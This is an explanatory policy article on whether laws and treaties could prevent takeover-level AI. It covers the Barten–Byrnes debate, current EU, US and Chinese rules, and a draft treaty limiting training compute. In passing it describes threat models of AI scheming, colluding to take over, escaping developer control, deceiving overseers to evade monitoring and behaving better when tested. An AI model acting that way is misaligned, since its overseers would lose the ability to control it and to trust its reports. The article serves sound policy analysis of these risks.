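# Can policy prevent takeover-level AI if development is gradual and awareness of existential risk rises?

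## What is the claim, and who disputes it?

Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) fear that a future AI system could permanently take control of the world from humans. They disagree about whether governments could stop anyone from building such a system. Optimists think governments could if AI improves gradually enough for people to see the danger coming, or if awareness of the danger grows for some other reason. Pessimists doubt that any available law, treaty or inspection scheme is strong enough, and note that alarm about other dangers has rarely led to adequate rules.

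Much of this argument takes place on internet forums where AI safety researchers publish and criticise each other's work. Otto Barten and Steven Byrnes set out the two positions there in a short exchange in 2025. Barten works for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of dangers such as an AI takeover. Byrnes researches how to make future AI safe if it learns the way a human brain does.

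### Takeover-level AI and other terms

Takeover-level AI is AI able to seize lasting control of the world from humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans in essentially all domains. A system could be takeover-level without being superintelligent, though people often treat the two as the same thing. Similarly, a colonel can stage a coup without being the best in the country at chemistry or chess.

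In January 2026 the Observatory and the campaign group PauseAI launched TakeOverBench, a website that tracks how close AI systems have come to being able to take over. Otto Barten (2026) explained in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* that the site follows nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, cyber-offence, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation (an AI's ability to spread copies of itself). Different combinations of these capabilities make different takeovers possible, and the site describes four scenarios. In the most familiar, an AI improves itself until humans can no longer control it. In another, *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, AI systems that already do different jobs in society take control together. This would require long-horizon planning, political strategy and situational awareness (an AI's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances), but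 none of the systems would have to surpass humans at science or at designing better AI.

These scenarios are sketches rather than forecasts, and nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to carry one out, so the site's scale relies on rough guesses. One of its measures is the length of tasks an AI can complete half the time, and the site at first set 100% at tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, objected that eight hours of autonomy would not be enough for a takeover and that METR's working lower bound was 40 hours. A week later the site had switched to 40, although Kwa had by then called that figure an initial guess.

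A ban on superintelligence alone could come too late, since a less capable system might already be able to take over. In later forum comments, Barten suggested that self-improvement may hit a ceiling well below superintelligence, because an AI that rewrites its own algorithms still needs data and hardware. That would be reassuring only if the ceiling were also below takeover level.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, so a lasting takeover would count even if everybody survived. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. A policy lever is anything a government can use to change what AI developers do, such as a law, licence, export control, inspection or treaty.

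Many proposed policies target compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. A government can find a project that needs a warehouse full of specialised chips far more easily than one that needs a single desktop computer, so whether these policies can work depends largely on how much compute takeover-level AI will require.

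### The exchange between Barten and Byrnes

In the post *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes predicts that a new kind of AI will replace large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, and will go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent within about two years at most. In a second post, *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), which is about alignment, Byrnes predicts that this new kind of AI will scheme against humans by default, and thinks that nobody yet knows how to prevent this.

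Barten replied in a comment under the second post. He agreed that a new AI design would probably matter more than language models and could lead to a takeover, though he put the overall chance of doom at about 10%. His main objection was that Byrnes, as Barten read the two posts, assumed AI would become more powerful than anyone can now imagine while governments would still have only today's policy tools.

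Barten thought the combination realistic only if the AI arrives very suddenly and existential-risk awareness does not rise beforehand. Awareness here means how far the public and policymakers connect AI with human extinction or loss of control. It could rise because development is gradual and visibly dangerous but survivable systems appear well before takeover-level AI, or because people successfully spread the message through books, podcasts, activism and statements by professors. If either happens, Barten argued, governments will have "insanely more regulatory options than we currently do". He was reasonably optimistic about regulating even a superintelligence that needs few FLOP, and thought this would probably not require mass surveillance.

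Fear can make governments willing to use measures that they would refuse today, and to that extent Barten is right that a forecast should not hold politics fixed. But those measures also have to work, and a stricter law would not make a small computer in a basement easier to find. Barten's optimism about low-FLOP systems therefore depends on some specific way of controlling them, which the comment did not describe.

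Byrnes asked about exactly this. He was not sure what levers Barten had in mind, and he doubted that an adequate one would turn up. His doubts rest on three kinds of evidence:

- Pandemics, biological weapons and climate change have all alarmed people without leading to rules that Byrnes considers adequate.
- People grow used to each advance in AI so quickly that abilities which would have seemed astonishing in 2003 have brought very little regulation.
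- In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that developers will be able to train human-level AI on roughly one gaming graphics card, which would put superintelligence within reach of tens of thousands of groups and individuals.

Rising awareness does least to answer the point about cheap AI. Other dangers and habituation are reasons to doubt that governments will want to act strongly, so a large enough shift in public opinion could overcome them. If Byrnes is right about the hardware, though, even determined governments would have far too many places to search.

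Barten replied that research on the levers was under way. He granted that pandemic and climate policy had "been a mess", but denied that failure in one field proves failure in another. In 2026, he and Raymond Koopmanschap published a study of how to verify and enforce a halt to AI development, which they introduced in *Is a pause enforceable* (2026).

The two also agreed on a good deal. Byrnes wrote that communication, existential-risk awareness and gradual development are all generally good "on present margins", meaning that a little more of each would help as things stand, and Barten welcomed this. Byrnes expects the benefit to be modest. In *Foom & Doom 1* he wrote that public outreach would delay dangerous AI only slightly, though it would also strengthen safety research. He also warned that when campaigners criticize language models, researchers trying to replace those models with something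 more powerful can present themselves as allies. On this view, awareness helps much less if people learn to fear the wrong kind of system.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, is far more pessimistic than Barten about what an unregulated superintelligence would do, but it agrees with him that governments could prevent one. In *The Problem*, the institute says it expects human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. It also says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

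Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim that governments lack a means of controlling AI development. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they argue that credible mechanisms for controlling compute already exist, despite remaining technical and political challenges, and that the system should be built now. They and Byrnes could both be right if compute controls work well for projects that need a lot of compute and poorly for those that need very little.

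### Would regulation be necessary if researchers solved alignment?

Byrnes works on alignment in response to the danger. He describes solving alignment as necessary but not sufficient, since another group could still build a misaligned superintelligence sooner or later. Barten (2023) had based an argument on this problem two years before the exchange, in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*. Barten observed that a safe AI does not stop anyone from building an unsafe one, so the danger lasts as long as anyone can build or run such a system without safety measures, whether on purpose or by mistake.

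Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, proposed a solution called a pivotal act, in which the first aligned AI would do something drastic to prevent anyone from ever building an unaligned one. The stock example is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. Barten observed that the leading companies did not appear to be planning a pivotal act. In the 2025 exchange he added that they probably never would, because it would be illegal and extremely risky, and nobody would blame developers for not carrying one out.

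Barten argued that if no AI will shut out unsafe developers, regulation has to do it. Regulation that can keep almost everyone away from advanced AI can also keep the leading companies away from it, which would amount to a pause. If governments could maintain that pause for as long as necessary, they would remove the existential risk without anyone having solved alignment. Barten concluded that people who want to reduce that risk should put regulation first. He would still allow companies to build advanced AI if they could prove it safe.

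Barten may be right that the means of enforcement would be nearly identical whether regulation covered almost everyone or everyone. But covering everyone would face more opposition, because leading companies have reason to support rules that bind only their competitors and to fight rules that bind themselves. The argument also shows at most that the world needs such regulation, not that governments can provide it.

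Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on advanced AI, rejected the premise in a reply under Barten's post, arguing that a properly aligned AI could defend the world against any unaligned AI that came later. An AI trustworthy enough to do research and to run industry and security forces could develop technology to its limits and build an industrial base from unclaimed resources in space. A later unaligned AI would then be unable to close the gap in resources, even if it caught up technologically.

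He went through the weapons a newcomer might try. Physical barriers, detection and sterilisation could block biological attacks. A rich defender could find any software flaw that a poor attacker could, and fix it first. Millions of interceptors could meet each nuclear strike. If physics allowed a weapon that let a small group destroy a much larger civilisation, the larger civilisation would discover it first and could safely enforce a ban. So a ban on unaligned AI would remain essential after human-level AI arrived only if alignment had failed.

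Barten answered that an aligned AI has to be aligned to people, and that most people would be frightened by an AI growing more powerful than they are and would want to rein it in, even if its makers vouched for it. An AI that took their wishes seriously could not start building in space until the public agreed, which might take a long time. Barten also argued that takeover-level AI need not be superintelligent. It might be able to take over the world but not to build a large industrial base in space, in which case the defence that Shulman described would not exist when the world first needed it.

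In his next reply, Shulman wrote that as AI visibly becomes more powerful, people will become more afraid of a disaster but also more eager to get the technology before their rivals do. He thought that policies motivated by this fear would face great difficulty whenever they conflicted with the race, and saw evidence of this in US congressional hearings and in the rejection of a public letter calling for a pause. Barten, in 2025, treated rising awareness as pushing only toward regulation. If Shulman is right, gradual development could give governments plenty of warning and still leave them less willing to stop.

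In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) examined whether defensive AI could hold off a hostile takeover-level AI. They pointed out that only the defender has to obey the law, and that an attacker can break the whole defence by winning in any one domain that suffices for takeover. They judged the balance between offence and defence uncertain, so an existential threat might remain even after researchers had solved alignment, and they recommended several imperfect layers of protection. Barten has called this balance "a giant crux" and said he would act quite differently if he saw plausible arguments that defence will win.

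Even on Shulman's view, regulation might still be needed. The defence he describes begins once a trustworthy AI exists and has a secure lead. His argument does not rule out a careless developer building an unaligned takeover-level system before then. If defence is likely to work after that point, governments would have to prevent this for a shorter time, perhaps a few years rather than indefinitely. That would be much easier, but they would have to do it when competition was fiercest.

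### Four conditions for success

Barten expressed the optimistic view compactly in his later comments. If public awareness rose to a tipping point, he would be "mostly optimistic" that the world could implement and enforce a global AI safety treaty. Several things have to go right between the awareness and the enforcement, and it helps to separate them:

1. Enough warning. People with power over AI policy recognise the danger while they still have time to act.
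2. Political will. They accept the cost of acting, including lost profits and the fear that a rival country will pull ahead.
3. An adequate policy. They choose a measure that would in fact prevent takeover-level AI if everyone obeyed it.
4. Enforceability. They can detect and stop those who do not obey, in every country that matters and for as long as the danger lasts.

Prevention fails if any one of the conditions is not met. Warning doesn't help if governments see the danger and decide to race anyway. Governments determined to act can choose the wrong measure, such as limiting giant data centres when the dangerous system needs only a few chips. A well-designed treaty fails if inspectors miss one project, because a single takeover-level AI may be enough to take over. If the warning comes too late, there isn't enough time to agree on a policy and enforce it.

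Even if each condition is likely to be met, all four together may not be. If each has a 70% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones have been, the chance that all four hold is about 24%. At 56% each, it falls to about 10%. These figures are only illustrations, and much of the dispute is about how far meeting the earlier conditions helps with the later ones. Barten's central idea is that the conditions support one another, because a truly alarmed public makes governments bolder, and bold governments will fund better policies and stricter inspections. Byrnes's case for cheap AI is, in effect, that this support fails at the last condition, where the obstacle is physical.

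A policy that fails to prevent takeover-level AI may still delay it. If the delay lasted five years, researchers could spend that time on alignment and governments could spend it on defences. Another commenter under Barten's 2023 post wrote that most plans he knew of combine regulation with helpful AI. In these plans, regulation gives people time to use the AI, which in turn strengthens the regulation. He added that this assumes AI does not advance too suddenly.

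### Is a 10% chance enough?

Barten also argued that Byrnes's examples of failed policy prove little because they are only a few cases. A sound version of the argument, he said, would have to be statistical. If 90% of policies had gone wrong, for example, one could give this policy a 90% chance of going wrong too. He believed the true share of failures was lower, and that even a 10% chance of reducing existential risk would make the attempt worthwhile.

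The demand for a success rate is fair, but it also applies to Barten, who gave no count of successes and failures. Government policies in general are the wrong group to count, because most do not try to stop companies and armies everywhere from building something they badly want. A useful rate would have to come from attempts to restrain such technologies. Byrnes's cases are more relevant, but he picked a handful of them to make a point.

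The 10% argument is about stakes. If the risk of extinction is 10% and a policy has a 10% chance of removing it entirely, trying the policy lowers the risk by one percentage point, to 9%. With about eight billion people alive, that would prevent about 80 million expected deaths, which would justify a very large effort.

This is a good reason to try, and Byrnes had little reason to reject it, since he already agreed that such efforts help at the margin. But it isn't evidence that the effort will succeed. Barten proposed 10% for the sake of argument, and the calculation would also favour trying at 2%. The argument also doesn't settle how to divide money and talent between regulation and alignment research, since anyone who gives alignment a 10% chance can make the same case for it. And it assumes that a failed attempt leaves the world no worse off. If a policy could fail in a way that drove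 AI projects into secrecy or gave some government dangerous powers, the calculation would have to include that harm. With nine failures expected for every success, even a modest harm would count for a lot.

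## Can the laws now in force stop a dangerous AI system?

As of December 2026, the EU, the United States and China do not require developers to get permission before training an AI model, however powerful. Existing laws mostly require developers to assess and report dangers. Some authorities can also keep a model off the market, but that might come too late, because a takeover-level AI could escape, or its developer could put it to work internally, before it was offered for sale.

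### The EU AI Act

The EU has the most demanding of these laws. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly a risk of serious harm across the Union. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official text, a model is ordinarily put in this class if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, after the model passes that threshold or the developer learns that it will. This period can begin before training ends because developers have to reserve computers for a large run in advance, according to *Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, but only if it knows the model exists.

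*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer of such a model to test it, protect it from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to the model. Under *Article 93* it can also "request" that the company reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw it. A company that ignores the request faces a fine under *Article 101* of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*), which is about eleven days' revenue. A fine that large would deter most ordinary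 misconduct, but it might not deter a company that believed its next model would be worth more than the rest of its business.

The Act is weakest when a company keeps its model in-house. It applies to developers that place a model on the EU market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used only for research and development before they reach that market. However, the European Commission wrote in an FAQ on its enforcement powers that companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Companies therefore have duties during training if they plan to sell the model in Europe, but a company that keeps its best model inside a Californian laboratory can argue that it has none.

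It is also unclear whether the Commission could halt a training run. The "mitigation measures" in Article 93 might include this, but the article's only explicit stopping powers concern a model's availability on the market, so a court would probably have to decide.

The Commission is unlikely to begin with a confrontation. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, says it prefers to start with technical discussions with companies. Christoph describes the responsible unit as small and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. When the Commission began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, it opened proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

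### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, includes a model evading its developer's control, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

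SB 53 deals explicitly with internal use, while the EU's position on it is unclear. But California cannot order a company to stop. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than two minutes of revenue for Alphabet.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and it creates a supervisory office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The legislature's original bill would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was dropped in negotiations between the governor and the legislature.

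The federal government could override both laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can pass a law that overrides it. A bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

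### Federal powers in the United States

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a way for developers to show the government their strongest models before release. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.

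All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as part of a continuing shift in federal attention from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security. A model that was very good at deceiving its developers but mediocre at hacking might not qualify.

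Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to require the AI developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the night it received the directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It believed the government was reacting to what the company considered a minor technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. Commerce withdrew the controls after a review with the company, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

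So the US government can take a commercial model off the market within hours and with very little process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

The legal basis is doubtful, however. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that someone who prompts a model receives an answer without ever seeing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Commerce could respond that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of those answers. According to the essay, that argument is hard to reconcile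 with how the rules treat ordinary software. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order. Commerce has a stronger claim to control exports of the weights.

Even if courts upheld such an order, it would not stop American employees from training the model or using it inside the company.

Exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department to send the most advanced AI chips to China and some other destinations. The United States can use these controls to make it harder for a foreign project to obtain compute, but it cannot use them against a project at home. The controls also change with trade policy. In 2025 the government rescinded a rule that would have capped chip exports country by country. Later that year, during trade talks with China, it suspended until 10 November 2026 a rule extending export restrictions to companies linked to blacklisted ones, according to the law firm Miller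 & Chevalier.

### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A safety framework from a national standards committee discusses loss of control over AI, but it is not binding.

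The Chinese government could probably halt a domestic project by pressuring the company, whatever powers the measures give it. But officials would have to know about the danger and want to stop the project, and no published rule requires a developer to tell them about a dangerous model it has not released.

### The powers compared

| Law or power | Who is covered, and the trigger | Can an authority block training or internal use? | Can it block release? | Maximum penalty |
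|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers selling general-purpose models in the EU; over 10²⁵ FLOP or designation | Unclear | Yes, within the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers over 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
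| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer; advanced cyber capabilities | No | No | None |
| US export controls on models | A company that Commerce names in a letter | Only use by foreign nationals | Yes, on doubtful legal grounds | $1 million and 20 years in prison per wilful violation |
| US export controls on chips | Exporters of advanced chips to restricted buyers or places | Only indirectly, by denying chips to foreign projects | No | As for models |
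| China's Interim Measures | Generative AI services for the public | No express power | Yes | Up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law, plus suspension |

The FLOP thresholds would not cover the kind of AI that worries Byrnes, which needs little compute. A gaming card performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 3,000 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU could designate a smaller model, but someone would first have to tell the Commission about it.

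### A company finds that its model may be able to take over

Suppose a Californian company with several billion dollars of revenue is using more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that it intends to sell in Europe. On a Monday in December 2026, its safety team concludes from tests that the half-trained model could probably escape the company's control and might be able to take over. The model has not yet tried to do either. The team wants to stop training, but the chief executive wants to finish.

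On the first day, no AI-specific law requires the company to pause or notify anyone. California's reporting deadlines start only with a "critical safety incident", which does not include an alarming test result. If the model had deceived its developers outside a test to evade their monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company would have 15 days to report it. The deadline would be 24 hours if the company judged that there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

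An employee might report the problem sooner. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. In this example, such a report is probably the quickest way for officials to learn of the problem if management stays silent.

The company should have told the Commission about the model by the end of the second week at the latest, and probably did so months earlier, when it planned the run. But that notice concerns the amount of compute, not the test result. The company must also assess and mitigate the risk, though at first it chooses the mitigation itself. If the Commission learns of the finding, it can ask for access to the model, have it evaluated and request measures from the company. Before it can fine the company, it has to send preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The training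 run could easily be over by then.

Within about three months, California's Office of Emergency Services should receive a summary of the company's assessment of risks from internal use. The office can pass the summary on, but it cannot stop the project.

The company's own promises could bind it sooner. If its published framework commits it to stopping at this level of danger, continuing would break Californian law and could cost it $1 million. But the company could rewrite the framework if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

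The federal government could move fastest. If an official learned of the finding on Monday, the Commerce Department could send the company a letter that afternoon, like the one it sent Anthropic. The letter would keep foreign nationals, including some of the company's researchers, away from the model. That might badly disrupt the project, but the remaining staff could continue training the model.

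To order a complete halt, the president would probably have to stretch a law written for another purpose. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht suggests that a president could quickly bring a leading AI company under near-governmental control by using export laws and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Leicht also thinks formal orders may be unnecessary, because officials already let companies know they want a say in important decisions, and the companies comply for fear of something worse. He reports that OpenAI held back a series of models in 2026 after the administration asked it to.

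So someone outside the company could probably get the project halted if they knew about it in time and wanted to stop it. But none of the laws guarantees that anyone will know in time or want to stop it. A president who believed a rival country was close behind might tell the company to hurry.

### Is a sandwich more regulated than AI?

Byrnes has said that selling a sandwich is more regulated than training the most powerful AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, often makes a similar joke about sandwich shops in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) said his joke had become less true since California passed its AI law.

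Byrnes's remark about sandwich shops is still right about the kind of control that could prevent takeover-level AI. A sandwich shop in San Francisco needs a health permit before it opens, and an inspector who finds an immediate danger can close it on the spot. AI developers need no such permit to train a model, and no inspector has a clear power to shut down a training run. The remark is out of date on the number of duties and the size of fines, since no sandwich shop risks a €9 billion penalty.

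This is compatible with Barten's claim, which was about the options governments will have once they are frightened. But a permit for AI training would be an entirely new kind of control in all three jurisdictions, and it already has determined opponents. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, derides the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences.

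### Are weak laws better than none?

A law that cannot stop a dangerous project may still make a stronger law possible. Before governments can ban certain training runs, they need to know who is capable of them, and the EU's notification rule begins to identify those developers. Incident reports and whistleblower protections may reveal frightening behaviour while it is still survivable. Regulators also need practice, and an office that has spent three years evaluating models will be more useful in an emergency than one created during it.

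Leicht has another reason for wanting at least a minimal American statute soon. Without one, he expects control over AI to drift towards intelligence agencies and political appointees, who work in secret and answer to few people. He warns that hastily passed laws tend to make this worse, and gives the example of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Leicht would give independent evaluators a formal role, so that the companies and the security services are not the only ones with expertise. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

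Sceptics worry that these laws give false comfort, because a politician who has voted for one can tell voters that the problem is under control. Most leading companies published safety frameworks before California required them, so a legal duty to publish one may change little, and it could encourage companies to promise less. Mandatory tests will also mislead regulators if models can detect that they are being tested and behave better because of it.

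Small measures also do not reliably lead to bigger ones. A 1983 review by Arthur Beaman and colleagues examined whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to grant a large one. The results were mixed, and in some experiments people became less willing. The experiments tested individuals rather than legislatures, so they are weak evidence either way, but they give no reason to count on a modest law being followed by a stronger one.

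Political effort is limited too, and a group that spends two years on a reporting bill can't spend those years on a ban. This matters less when the weak bill is the only one on offer. Supporting SB 53 did not take votes away from a Californian ban on superintelligence, because the legislature was not considering one. A weak law is a much bigger problem when it blocks stronger ones. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would block stronger state laws for three years, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Whether it is worth giving up state laws for a federal one depends on what the federal law contains and whether the states would have gone further.

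The value of weak laws also depends on how quickly AI improves. If AI develops gradually, regulators could learn from several alarming but survivable systems and ask for more power after each one. If development is as sudden as Byrnes expects, a quarterly summary to an emergency office will give regulators little to learn from.

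## What would a policy strong enough to prevent takeover-level AI contain?

A policy against takeover-level AI needs a rule that tells developers what they may not do, an institution that decides who has broken the rule and punishes them, and technical means of checking compliance. Existing AI laws supply some of the institutions and a little of the checking, but none forbids training a system because it would be too powerful.

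A rule to prevent takeover-level AI is hard to write because it has to stop a project before the dangerous system exists, when nobody can prove that the system would be dangerous. Some proposals would therefore ban all training runs above a certain size. Others would let training continue until tests reveal a problem, and still others would build the institutions before writing the rule.

### A ban on large training runs

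The most detailed proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It includes a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles, which would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". An inspector can't apply that definition to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the rules that developers would have to follow day to day limit compute instead:

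| FLOP used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The last row covers models that are already in circulation. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, but they can try to stop people from making them much more capable.

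These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would have banned it. The EU's extra duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which the treaty bans training. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous system, and better algorithms make models of a given size more capable each year. They would allow exceptions, under supervision, for technologies such as medical tools and self-driving cars.

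An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only when all its members agreed. A technical body beneath it would approve training runs and track chips day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a compute threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

### Control over chips and research

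Governments can enforce a FLOP limit only if they know where the computers are and what they are running. The draft therefore covers every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to place all such clusters in sites it has declared to the technical body.

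Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and be monitored, while the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a monitored building and use it over the internet. Inspectors would monitor chip use with cameras and power readings, and could rerun some of the work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. If they could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

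The size limit is consistent with the FLOP limits, since someone with 16 unmonitored H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A lower limit would be safer, but it would affect more ordinary owners, and according to the paper, clusters of fewer than 100 chips would probably already be hard to find.

New chips are easier to control because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Under the treaty, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and the Council could cap yearly production. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this, since China is very unlikely to accept it as a member state. Under the proposal, Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

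Even perfect control over chips would not be enough if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. A single invention can make this happen sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have saved about two years of progress.

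So the treaty also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and improvements to AI chips. Officials would ban some of this work and allow the rest under supervision. Members would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the banned research. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. The proposal describes the restrictions as unfortunate but necessary to prevent superintelligence.

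Byrnes's forecast is a problem for this design. A gaming card would take about three years to perform even 10²² FLOP. If one such card can train human-level AI in less time, the compute limits never apply and only the research ban could prevent it. The proposal concedes that the agreement would not be robust to a new kind of AI that needed far less compute.

### Countries that refuse to join

A halt in one country would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but ignored everyone else, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

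The treaty gives other countries a reason to join, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders. A country that stayed out could still rent monitored chips abroad. If it tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. Any member could, as a last resort, sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as an act of aggression. They could use the same measures against one another.

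A member country could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. A small country might comply, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so. The threat of an air strike is also much less credible against a country with nuclear weapons. The paper acknowledges that North Korea left the main nuclear treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

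### One legal training run and one illegal one

Suppose the Netherlands has joined, and a Dutch company wants to train a model for legal translation with 5 × 10²² FLOP. It rents 160 H100s in a monitored data centre, which can finish in about four days. Before training starts, the Dutch government reports the run to the technical body and gives the body's staff supervised access to the code and the data. American and Chinese inspectors come to the data centre, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and sign. Either of them can refuse. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

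If the company's engineers have invented a more efficient training method, the inspectors cannot approve the run, because the method is not on the list. They may also want to know how the engineers came up with it, since the invention could be evidence of banned research.

Suppose an American company wants to train a general-purpose model the size of DeepSeek-V3. The run would be three times over the limit, so applying for permission would be pointless. Training on 16 unmonitored chips would take six years. Training on 1,600 chips, worth about $50 million at 2025 prices, would take 22 days, but the company would have to misuse chips in a monitored building or assemble a secret cluster. The treaty presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove the company's intent.

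If the American government discovers the run, it must stop and report it. Enforcement is harder if the government is protecting the company and Chinese intelligence finds out. China can then demand an explanation, due within five days, and request a site inspection. The United States would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's order. In theory, the whole process could take about a week, which is fast enough if China learns of the run early.

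But the Council can order an inspection only if all its members agree, so the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory. China would then be left with sanctions, which work slowly, and with sabotage or an attack, for which the treaty requires no prior vote. Under these rules, a country could find it easier to bomb a suspicious data centre than to inspect it. Negotiators could fix this by removing the suspected country's veto, but both governments might refuse to sign such a treaty.

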